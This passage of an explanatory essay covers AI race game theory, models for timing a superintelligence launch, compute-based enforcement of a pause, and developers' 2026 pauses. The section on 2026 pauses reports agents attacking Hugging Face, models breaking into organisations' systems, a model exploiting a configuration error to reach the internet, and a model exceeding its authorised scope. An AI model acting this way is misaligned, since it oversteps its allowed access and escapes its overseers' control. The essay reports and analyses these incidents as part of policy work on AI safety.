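If the rival rushes, rushing is the better reply, because 0.33 is more than 0.16. If the rival waits, waiting is better only if 0.9*v* exceeds 0.5, so *v* must be above about 0.56. If *v* is between about 0.37 and 0.56, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since each country would rush whatever the other did but both would prefer that neither rushed. If *v* is below about 0.37, both would rather race than settle for the compromise.

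A compromise is presumably worth between 0.4 and 1. If it is worth 0.7, the midpoint, waiting together is worth 0.63 to each country and breaking away is worth 0.5. Each country then needs only to believe that the other will wait to keep waiting itself, even without the threat of punishment. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

Each country still has to trust its rival. If *v* is 0.6, a country should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to wait too. The threshold falls to 57% if *v* is 0.7 and 35% if *v* is 0.9. This is why Carlsmith objects to the attitude that a rival will obviously defect. A government that acts on that belief makes it self-fulfilling by giving its rival a good reason to race.

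The table assumes that only the winner's system matters, but both countries might finish, and each system might pose a separate danger. In the extreme case where their safety efforts succeeded or failed independently, humanity would survive both systems only 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Rushing against a rival that rushes would then be worth about 0.14, less than the 0.16 from staying out. As long as *v* exceeded 0.56, the only rational outcome would be for both to wait.

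All of this requires both players to believe in the risk. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is zero gets 1 by rushing against a rival that waits and only *v* by waiting, so it rushes. It also rushes if its rival rushes. It wouldn't even sign a treaty under which everyone waits unless *v* exceeded 0.7, the average payoff from winning and losing the race. The other country then does better by rushing too, however frightened it is.

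Even partial disbelief can have this effect. If *v* is 0.7, a government that expects waiting to remove the risk entirely will still rush past a waiting rival unless it estimates the risk of rushing at more than 30%. A government that takes the danger seriously and estimates it at 20% would still race. The stag hunt therefore depends on unusually high estimates of the risk, or on a compromise that both sides like nearly as much as winning.

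Better risk evaluation could raise those estimates. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks agreement between the United States and China is more plausible than people assume. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but if progress is gradual, they will later be able to see this from what existing systems can do. But if progress speeds up sharply, Ord expects that the first developer to set off self-improving AI could end up many effective years ahead. That would make winning more valuable and losing worse at the time when governments most needed to trust each other.

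### What delay costs people now living

Even a delay that everyone agreed to would have a downside. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom deliberately takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations to later work.

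His first calculation has only two options, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

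The 97% is the extinction risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, which doesn't make it an acceptable risk. The calculation assumes that nobody can wait for a safer launch and that nobody minds staking 40 years of life on a small chance of 1,400. Extinction is also narrower than loss of control, since some or all people might survive an AI takeover.

Bostrom's second model lets people wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The launch date that maximises expected years of life is

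*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom works out the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
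| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are shares of the remaining risk. Waiting is pointless when safety progress is slow, unless the starting risk is very high, and it soon becomes unnecessary when progress is fast. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions. Discounting future years of life lengthens the best delay, while assuming that life after superintelligence is much better shortens it. Risk aversion makes people more patient, but less than one might expect. In one version with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the risk is still about 21% at the best launch date.

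He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because they can then study the actual system. If so, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it resembles Carlsmith's case for using restraint in the sweet spot.

Safety tests let developers decide when to launch based on the results, rather than fixing a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results make further waiting unnecessary. In another, they push it back from 1.3 years to 3.2.

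Delay also harms some people more than others. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Policies that give extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the delay further.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That fairly describes the paper's advice to move fast at first, but it leaves out the pause that follows. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

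Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attacked its moral premise, the person-affecting view. One pointed out that a count of healthy years leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Another argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tenuous chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he considers the view a plausible part of a more complicated truth, but doesn't endorse it as the whole truth.

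### When to stop waiting

Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context a "morally glaring omission". He also doubts that the model captures what living people want. If it did, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and most of them clearly aren't.

But Carlsmith accepts the structure of the argument and applies it to civilization as a whole. He puts an individual's background risk of dying during the wait at 0.75% a year (about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people). He puts civilization's background risk of an existential catastrophe from another source, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, he says, another year of delay would be worth it if it cut misalignment risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would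 be easy for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high but admits he hasn't fully traced the difference. Much of the gap between 2.5% and 0.75% arises because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, and 2.5% is the constant rate that would give them 40 more years on average. The lower figure is better for a delay of a few years, but 2.5% is closer for a delay of several decades.

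One can derive a stopping rule from this. Let *b* be the yearly background risk and *R* the misalignment risk if the launch happened now. The chance of surviving until time *t* and then launching successfully is

*V*(*t*) = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *R*(*t*))

Waiting raises this chance as long as its derivative is positive, which is true when

yearly fall in *R* > *b*(1 − *R*)

The right-hand side is the loss from a year's delay, because background risk can destroy only the successful outcomes that were still available. Binder (2021) had already worked out a version of this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

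Now suppose *R* starts at 20% and decays exponentially with a time constant of five years, falling by about 18% of its remaining value each year. Launching immediately has an 80% chance of success.

| Yearly background risk | Best delay | Risk left at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (existential catastrophe) | About 18 years | 0.5% | 98% |
| 0.75% (individual death, Carlsmith) | About 8.5 years | 3.6% | 90% |
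| 2.5% (individual death, Bostrom) | About 3 years | 11% | 83% |

The gains in the right-hand column matter as much as the delays. With a background risk of 0.1%, waiting gains nearly 18 percentage points. With 2.5%, even a perfectly timed delay gains less than 3, so a pause that went slightly wrong could easily do more harm than good.

The best delay depends heavily on the time constant, which is assumed to be five years. With a background risk of 0.1%, a time constant of one year gives a best delay of about 5 years, and a time constant of twenty years gives about 46. With a background risk of 0.75%, the best delay rises from 3.3 years to about 10.5 as the time constant goes from one year to ten, then falls to zero at a time constant of about 33 years. Nobody knows the real rate of decline or whether the decline would be smooth. If the risk levelled off at 5% after a few years of easy gains,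 further waiting would be wasted. Two people who agree on the present risk and on how much future generations matter can therefore still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

### Demands for near-certain safety

Some advocates of restraint want it to continue until there is a formal proof that AI is safe, or an overwhelming consensus. Carlsmith thinks such standards can be a mistake even in an ideal world, because background risk accumulates during the wait. In the 0.1% case above, the best time to launch is when misalignment risk has fallen to about 0.5%. Waiting for 0.01% would take almost 20 years longer, which would remove less than half a percentage point of misalignment risk and add nearly 2 points of background risk.

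A 1% risk is not necessarily low enough to go ahead. With the same time constant, another year of waiting still removes about 0.2 points of risk, against a loss of 0.1 points from the delay, so waiting remains worthwhile for about three and a half more years. If safety research had stalled, the same 1% would be a reason to go ahead. No fixed safety threshold works in both cases, because the right one depends on how fast the risk is falling.

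Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Similarly, in the table, a planner who cares only about people now alive launches at a risk between 3.6% and 11%. Such a planner might use better safety techniques to launch sooner, so Binder warns that spreading those techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

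Very high standards also make it more likely that a pause never ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance that society would impose a de facto ban with no end date. Bostrom suggests this could happen if each new group of people in charge is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so postpones the launch again.

Under the stopping rule, if a permanent ban counted as a total loss, the delays in the table would beat an immediate launch only if the chance of the ban becoming permanent stayed below about 18% for the lowest background risk, 11% for the middle one and 3% for Bostrom's. But a permanent ban would be costly non-failure, which isn't as bad as extinction, so the limits are higher for anyone who thinks a future without superintelligence is still worth having. Carlsmith thinks a decision never to build it would be a serious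 mistake, but he doubts that people could keep to one.

### Future generations and a more dangerous pause

The case for a long delay rests mainly on future generations. If they matter as much as people alive today, the harm from a delay of ten or twenty years is tiny compared with losing everything that might come after, and the relevant background risk is the 0.1%. Bostrom accepts this, and notes that he showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best from this impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk. Someone who considers only people alive today can also favor a fairly long delay if they believe medicine will improve without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause grows from 6.3 years to 18 if ordinary death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch.

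The case for a short delay is strongest if one accepts that future people matter but disputes the 0.1% annual figure for background existential risk. A pause in frontier development leaves existing AI in use, and cheap AI could put biological weapons within reach of many more people before defences catch up. Carlsmith concludes that an ideally coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years, but his biggest doubt about that conclusion is this kind of rise in background risk. If the risk rose to 1% a year, the best delay in the example would drop from about 18 years to 7.

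The effect could also be smaller than that. Background risk counts against waiting only if superintelligence would remove it, and Carlsmith wouldn't be surprised if the years after superintelligence arrives were dangerous too. Weaker AI tools might reduce the background risk during a pause.

In the example, launching immediately would be the best choice only if background existential risk reached 5% a year, fifty times Carlsmith's estimate. If safety progress were ten times slower, 0.5% a year would be enough. So someone arguing against any delay has an easier time disputing the assumed rate of safety progress than claiming that background risk is much higher, and anyone defending a delay has to explain what researchers will achieve with the time.

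## Whether capability restraint can be made to hold

The calculations so far assume that a civilization can simply choose to delay. In practice, developers have to stop, their rivals must not overtake them while safety research goes on, and somebody has to decide when to start again. Carlsmith thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but he doubts that an international regime could last for decades.

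### Who restrains whom

A developer can hold back on its own in two ways. It can "burn a lead", which means slowing down only for as long as it stays ahead of its rivals, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several reasons to drop out even if others carry on. A developer may judge the risk too high, refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will, or hope to ease the pressure on the others.

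Other forms of restraint apply to several developers at once. A government can regulate the companies in its own country, states can make an agreement, or one state or coalition can impose restraint on the rest. Agreement and imposition overlap, because governments can use both offers and threats. Carlsmith contrasts two proposals. Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty in 2025 under which the United States and China would both willingly halt progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a strategy in 2024 in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead by blocking its adversaries' access to chips, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it.

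| Form of restraint | Who has to decide on it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Burning a lead | One developer | The length of the lead |
| Dropping out | One developer | The developers that carry on |
| Domestic regulation | One government | Developers in other countries |
| Agreement between states | Rival governments | Cheating and withdrawal |
| Imposed restraint | The strongest state or coalition | Resistance, possibly including war |

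Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A developer with a three-month lead can slow down for three months before rivals catch up, but the best delays in the stopping-rule example ranged from about 3 to 18 years.

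Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. Governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private companies won't solve themselves, and a law usually deters people if the state seriously tries to enforce it. Nobody has that kind of authority over states, and he isn't sure the world should want anyone to have it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that the world first build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, and then decide whether to use it. The Off Switch might later lead to a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers had good reason to believe further progress wouldn't be catastrophic.

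### Stopping, safety research and starting again

A rule that stops development, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", does not by itself make the next system safer. If every developer stopped for five years and nobody did safety research, their capability frontiers and safety ranges would not change.

Safety research therefore needs its own provisions. Researchers have to study fairly capable systems, and if AI does much of the research, they also need a lot of computing power. A ban that closed the data centres would stop this work too. If the ban exempted safety research, someone would have to distinguish that research from capability research, which is hard for work such as interpretability that can serve both.

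Another task is green-lighting, which means approving the next step once a safety standard has been met. It requires a standard, evidence that a developer meets it, and a judge whom everyone involved trusts. Without these, the pause would have no orderly end even if safety research succeeded. It would either become a permanent ban or collapse when a participant lost patience.

Carlsmith therefore prefers a regime that works like a responsible scaling policy, which requires a company to meet stricter safety standards at each new level of capability. The standards could also change with circumstances. If an unapproved project is catching up, insisting on near-perfect safety may only ensure that the least careful developer reaches the next level first.

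Carlsmith concedes that a plain stop is simpler and might still be worthwhile if the next step is extremely dangerous. A regime could also steer development towards safer products. He cites a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice more of the benefits than its supporters hope.

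### Chips as the lever, algorithms as the leak

Most proposals for enforcing restraint focus on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Frontier developers also need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Governments could require chips to report their location, connect only to approved machines, or prove what they were used for, and inspectors could visit the data centres.

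If a country expelled the inspectors, others might threaten to attack its data centres. Carlsmith suggests that the parties could build approved data centres where they would be easy to attack, so that each side knew the other could enforce the agreement. The threat of attack would discourage cheating, but a mistaken accusation could start a war.

The weakness of compute controls is that better algorithms reduce the amount of compute a developer needs. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. A holdout that stays outside the agreement can therefore catch up with a frozen frontier without acquiring a single extra chip. If *s* is the holdout's share of the frontier's compute and *g* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, the time it needs is

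*T* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

Halving every eight months makes *g* about 2.8. Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put *g* at about 6, and the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it between 16 and 60.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Holdout with 10% catches up in | Holdout with 1% catches up in | Largest share that keeps a holdout behind for three years |
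|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 4.4% |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 0.5% |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years | 0.02% |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.0005% |

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. That seems achievable at the slowest rate, where the coalition only has to keep each holdout below about 4% of the frontier's compute. At 6 times a year, the limit falls to half a percent. At 60 times a year, it falls to about one part in 200,000, and monitoring large data centres would hardly help.

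These figures extrapolate from a period when the leading developers had huge numbers of chips for experiments and other developers could learn from their results. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less compute to test their ideas. If it halved the pace, every catch-up time in the table would double. A holdout with 10% of the compute would need 2.6 years to catch up, instead of the 1.3 years implied by Epoch AI's rate.

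The pace could also increase if a holdout used AI to speed up its research, as the leading companies already do, or obtained more chips. If the holdout's compute grew by half each year, the 2.2 years in the top row would shrink to 1.6.

Catching up with the frontier isn't necessarily dangerous, however. If developers stop while a dangerous system would still need ten times the compute of the best existing one, a holdout with 10% of the frontier's compute has only 1% of what it needs. At the slowest rate, closing that gap takes 4.4 years. An early stop can therefore tolerate more cheating, an advantage to weigh against the benefits of waiting for the sweet spot.

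A regime could respond to better algorithms by tightening its limits on compute over time, as Carlsmith suggests. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the limit would have to fall to a sixty-fourth of its original level after four years. If it fell sixfold each year, the limit would have to fall to about a 1,300th. Eventually, rules written for a handful of AI companies would apply to many ordinary computer users.

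Governments could try to restrict algorithmic research, but a few researchers with a modest number of chips are much harder to find than a data centre. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years despite the ban. A surveillance system that could reliably find every secret AI project would itself be frightening.

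Suspicion of cheating could do as much damage as cheating itself. If each government expects its rivals to continue algorithmic research in secret, it has a reason to do the same, even if it believes the work is dangerous. Governments would then keep racing on algorithms after agreeing to stop racing on chips, and everyone would know that the agreement could not last indefinitely.

Developers who comply also face a problem when the pause ends. If a government bans large training runs for three years while algorithms keep improving at the slowest rate, the same chips will be about 23 times as effective for training when the ban ends. *We're Not Ready*, a forum essay on pauses and responsible scaling, warns that an "unpause" after such a partial ban could bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. A limit that allows development in stages would make the sudden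 jump in capabilities smaller.

### How rivals could approve each other's systems

Green-lighting is easier within one country. A company can show its trade secrets to a regulator that doesn't compete with it. The regulator can approve the next step without passing the secrets on, and the companies can keep competing. Aviation authorities, for example, certify aircraft but don't build them.

Carlsmith sees no equally neutral judge between rival states. Suppose the United States wants to train a more powerful system and submits its safety case to an international body. To judge the case, the body's staff may need to know how the system works and how its developers plan to train it. If some of the staff come from China, or might secretly work for it, American officials will expect the information to leak. Chinese officials would have the same worry about American staff.

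A leak would also shorten the pause for everyone else. Suppose a safety case reveals a method that cuts the compute requirement to a third. A holdout with 10% of the frontier's compute is then in the same position as one with 30% before the leak. If the requirement also halves every eight months, the holdout catches up in about 1.2 years instead of 2.2.

Rivals could avoid the problem by sharing their algorithms freely. But the leading country would then lose its algorithmic lead, which is a bigger concession than pausing with the lead intact. The concession would be smaller if the country's security were so poor that rivals were going to steal the algorithms anyway. Alternatively, states could agree to stop without a provision for starting again, which would make the agreement simpler but leave the problem of how to end it.

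They might also let inspectors test a system without seeing how its developer made it. This protects more secrets, but behavioural tests alone can't rule out rare, catastrophic failures. Such tests also come too late if the danger begins during training. Carlsmith hopes AI-assisted verification might help. For example, an AI system might examine the confidential evidence and disclose only its verdict, but both sides would first have to trust that system.

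A country that imposes restraint on another avoids most of the difficulty, because it doesn't have to submit its own plans to that country. But nobody outside the dominant country can then check whether its AI is safe.

### Harms and replies

Of the harms restraint could cause, Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. The danger is smaller with domestic regulation, since a regulator can order a halt without owning any AI. The danger is greater if governments merge development into a single project, or if one country uses AI-powered military superiority to enforce the rules. Without a neutral judge between states, the people who decide what is safe may also control the most powerful systems.

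Defenders of restraint reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, in whichever company or government wins. They add that extra time might let countries strengthen their checks and balances, and that an international body could have independent branches, transparency rules and an expiry date. These are good reasons to choose the form of restraint carefully, but they don't establish that restraint reduces the danger of concentrated power overall. Carlsmith points out that the concentration of power could get worse during a pause, whereas technical knowledge rarely declines.

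Imposed restraint could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals who see American AI development as a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action, even if AI couldn't give the United States the advantage they fear. They suggest the United States could demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Such restraint in how a country uses AI might make it easier for rivals to accept limits on how fast they develop it.

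A second objection is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. Democracies might regulate their own companies while other countries continued development, or give away secrets during green-lighting. An agreement could in principle hold all countries at their current positions, but the catch-up figures suggest that a lead in compute would lose value even during a well-enforced pause if algorithmic work continued in secret.

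Some advocates answer that a misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. That reply is strong if loss of control is likely, but if it is unlikely, permanent domination by an authoritarian state may be the greater danger. Carlsmith criticises some participants in the AI safety debate for refusing to acknowledge this trade-off. A verified agreement that includes the authoritarian states would reduce both risks, but it is the hardest kind to achieve.

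Restraint might also produce a backlash. If governments slow AI at great expense and nothing terrible happens, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary, even if the slowdown prevented a disaster. *We're Not Ready* warns that if rules depend on developers' honesty, cautious people might leave AI development while less cautious people race ahead. Clear evidence for each restriction, real enforcement and a way to lift the restriction would reduce these risks, which is another reason to plan for green-lighting from the start.

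Companies may also seek rules that protect them from competitors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs and smaller ones couldn't. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he leaves regulators to decide where that boundary lies. The same article cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically prominent. If he is right, capture is less likely, but the detailed provisions of an AI law could still favour the companies that help to write it.

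### When developers stopped in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic in effect withdrew its promise to drop out of the race if necessary and kept only the option of burning a lead.

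Developers stopped some of their work that summer, mostly after their own systems caused problems. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

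OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October.

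OpenAI announced this on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had restarted. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that frontier models would now train without internet access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems the day before. The pause produced safety progress, mainly by strengthening containment. But eleven days is very little time for research into the models' goals, and OpenAI alone decided when the work was good enough.

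Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Cancelling a release protects the public from one way a system could do harm. But the model already existed, so the decision did not hold back OpenAI's capability frontier.

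Anthropic's delay in November went further in one respect, because no incident had prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay beyond January if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. He still considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

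The company used the time to reassign staff and improve its security. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay.

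Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the delay could put Anthropic at a real competitive disadvantage. But outsiders cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone will decide when it is ready. The critic accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because its stock-market prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept expanding its existing product line, with new models in September and early November.

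Each of these was a decision by one developer about its own work. They are evidence that companies can halt training for days or weeks, even under strong commercial pressure. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for two years while its rivals continued, and Anthropic's February change suggests that it wouldn't.

### Attempts to bind rivals

Many people inside the companies recognised that a pause by one developer wasn't enough. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Like Carlsmith's case for building the brakes, the statement didn't call for an immediate pause.

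In an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development. This is some evidence that the race is a stag hunt, but endorsing a slowdown commits the companies to very little, so it is weak evidence of what they would do.

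A conditional promise would be more useful in a stag hunt. Fudan University describes a laboratory's proposal for a pause in which frontier developers in several countries would stop together, provided that compliance could be effectively verified. Tech Trenches dismissed an Anthropic pledge of this kind in June as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse to stop. That criticism is fair if nobody tries to organise the pause, but if somebody does, a conditional promise can help because each company can commit without risking being the only one to stop.

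Companies may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law could treat such an agreement as collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked American lawmakers whether one would be legal. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem and would also apply to companies that didn't want to cooperate.

Six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September, promising internal controls and external auditors, but it was voluntary and the government couldn't enforce it. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

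Amodei's second essay, published with the news of Anthropic's delay, proposed rules that would bind every American frontier developer. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain capability levels without corresponding improvements in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, significantly more capable model to build the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

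The waiting period would slow developers slightly at first, since they could still use their older models, and more later, as new models bring larger gains in research speed. If a new model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor, going without it for 90 days sets a developer back by about 15 days. If it doubles the speed, the setback is 45 days. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The rule would need inspectors who could tell capability research from safety research, and Chinese developers would be exempt.

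On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a flexible limit on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence may become. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before moving to the next level. UA.News notes that the proposal doesn't specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggested tracking intelligence with a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate this measure differently. For a limit to bind rival developers, they would all have to accept the same measure.

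Some critics think even a binding version of Anthropic's approach would be too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that Anthropic's attempt to set a good example also encourages other companies to race to superintelligence, and that its best practices remain "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law based on those practices could make the race more orderly but still leave it unsafe.

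In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help with green-lighting, and sharing them reveals fewer secrets than sharing a full safety case.

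The next summit, in Shenzhen, produced no limit on development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described that agreement as separate from the competition for AI supremacy.

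Carlsmith argues that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, citing the Allied mobilisation in the Second World War as an example of what countries can do when they believe the stakes are high. The events of 2026 partly support him. Within a few months, the heads of the largest AI companies went from competing over speed to asking for legal limits on it. But only governments can make such limits binding, and the American president's position changed much less.

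On 16 November, two days before the APEC leaders' summit opened in Shenzhen, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These controls could lengthen the American lead, but they also give China more reason to develop its own chips, which would make it harder to enforce a future agreement that relies on controlling the chip supply.

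## Waystations as intermediate goals

Carlsmith uses the term "waystation" for a milestone that people can plan for now because the rest of the way is easier from there, though it falls short of victory or costly non-failure. One example is an international agreement to limit AI development. Several strategies for reaching superintelligence safely begin with such an agreement, but none was in force at the end of November 2026.

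A waystation is a state that a civilization can reach, such as a global pause that holds. A lever is an ability that it can improve by degrees, as when better monitoring of data centres strengthens capability restraint. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, is the point at which a system is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Developers can cross one without wanting to, and crossing it doesn't make the final goal easier to reach.

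Most waystations are either a large improvement in one of the levers or access to a new source of labour. Carlsmith counts today's humans and AI systems as existing sources, and more advanced AI and enhanced human labour as possible future ones. Enhanced human labour is work by people much more capable than people today. It might come from biological changes, external tools or whole brain emulation, which is running a copy of a human brain on a computer accurately enough to keep its abilities and motives.

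In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong suggested adding the idea of an "endgame", a state in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to decide carefully what to do next. Some waystations are endgames, and the same state can be an endgame in one strategy and an intermediate stop in another. Victory as Carlsmith defines it need not be an endgame, because it doesn't require safety to last. A ban on superintelligence that everyone could rely on for centuries would be an endgame even if it gave up most of the benefits. Carlsmith accepts that his own goal is in some sense a waystation, since he plans only as far as safe access to a minimal superintelligence.

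### Pivotal acts

A "pivotal act" is a single action that drastically improves the world's prospects of surviving advanced AI. Under such plans, people build an AI system powerful enough to carry out the act and then use it to do so. Carlsmith cites a strategy that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) outlined in 2017, and quotes its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would accept an AI that carried out such an act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk only makes sense to someone who thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction.

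Carlsmith doesn't take that for granted, and he objects to assuming that the world is doomed unless somebody saves it. His more important objection is that safety can improve through many actions by many people, none of them decisive. He takes this point from Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that the search for single pivotal acts leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI labs should do.

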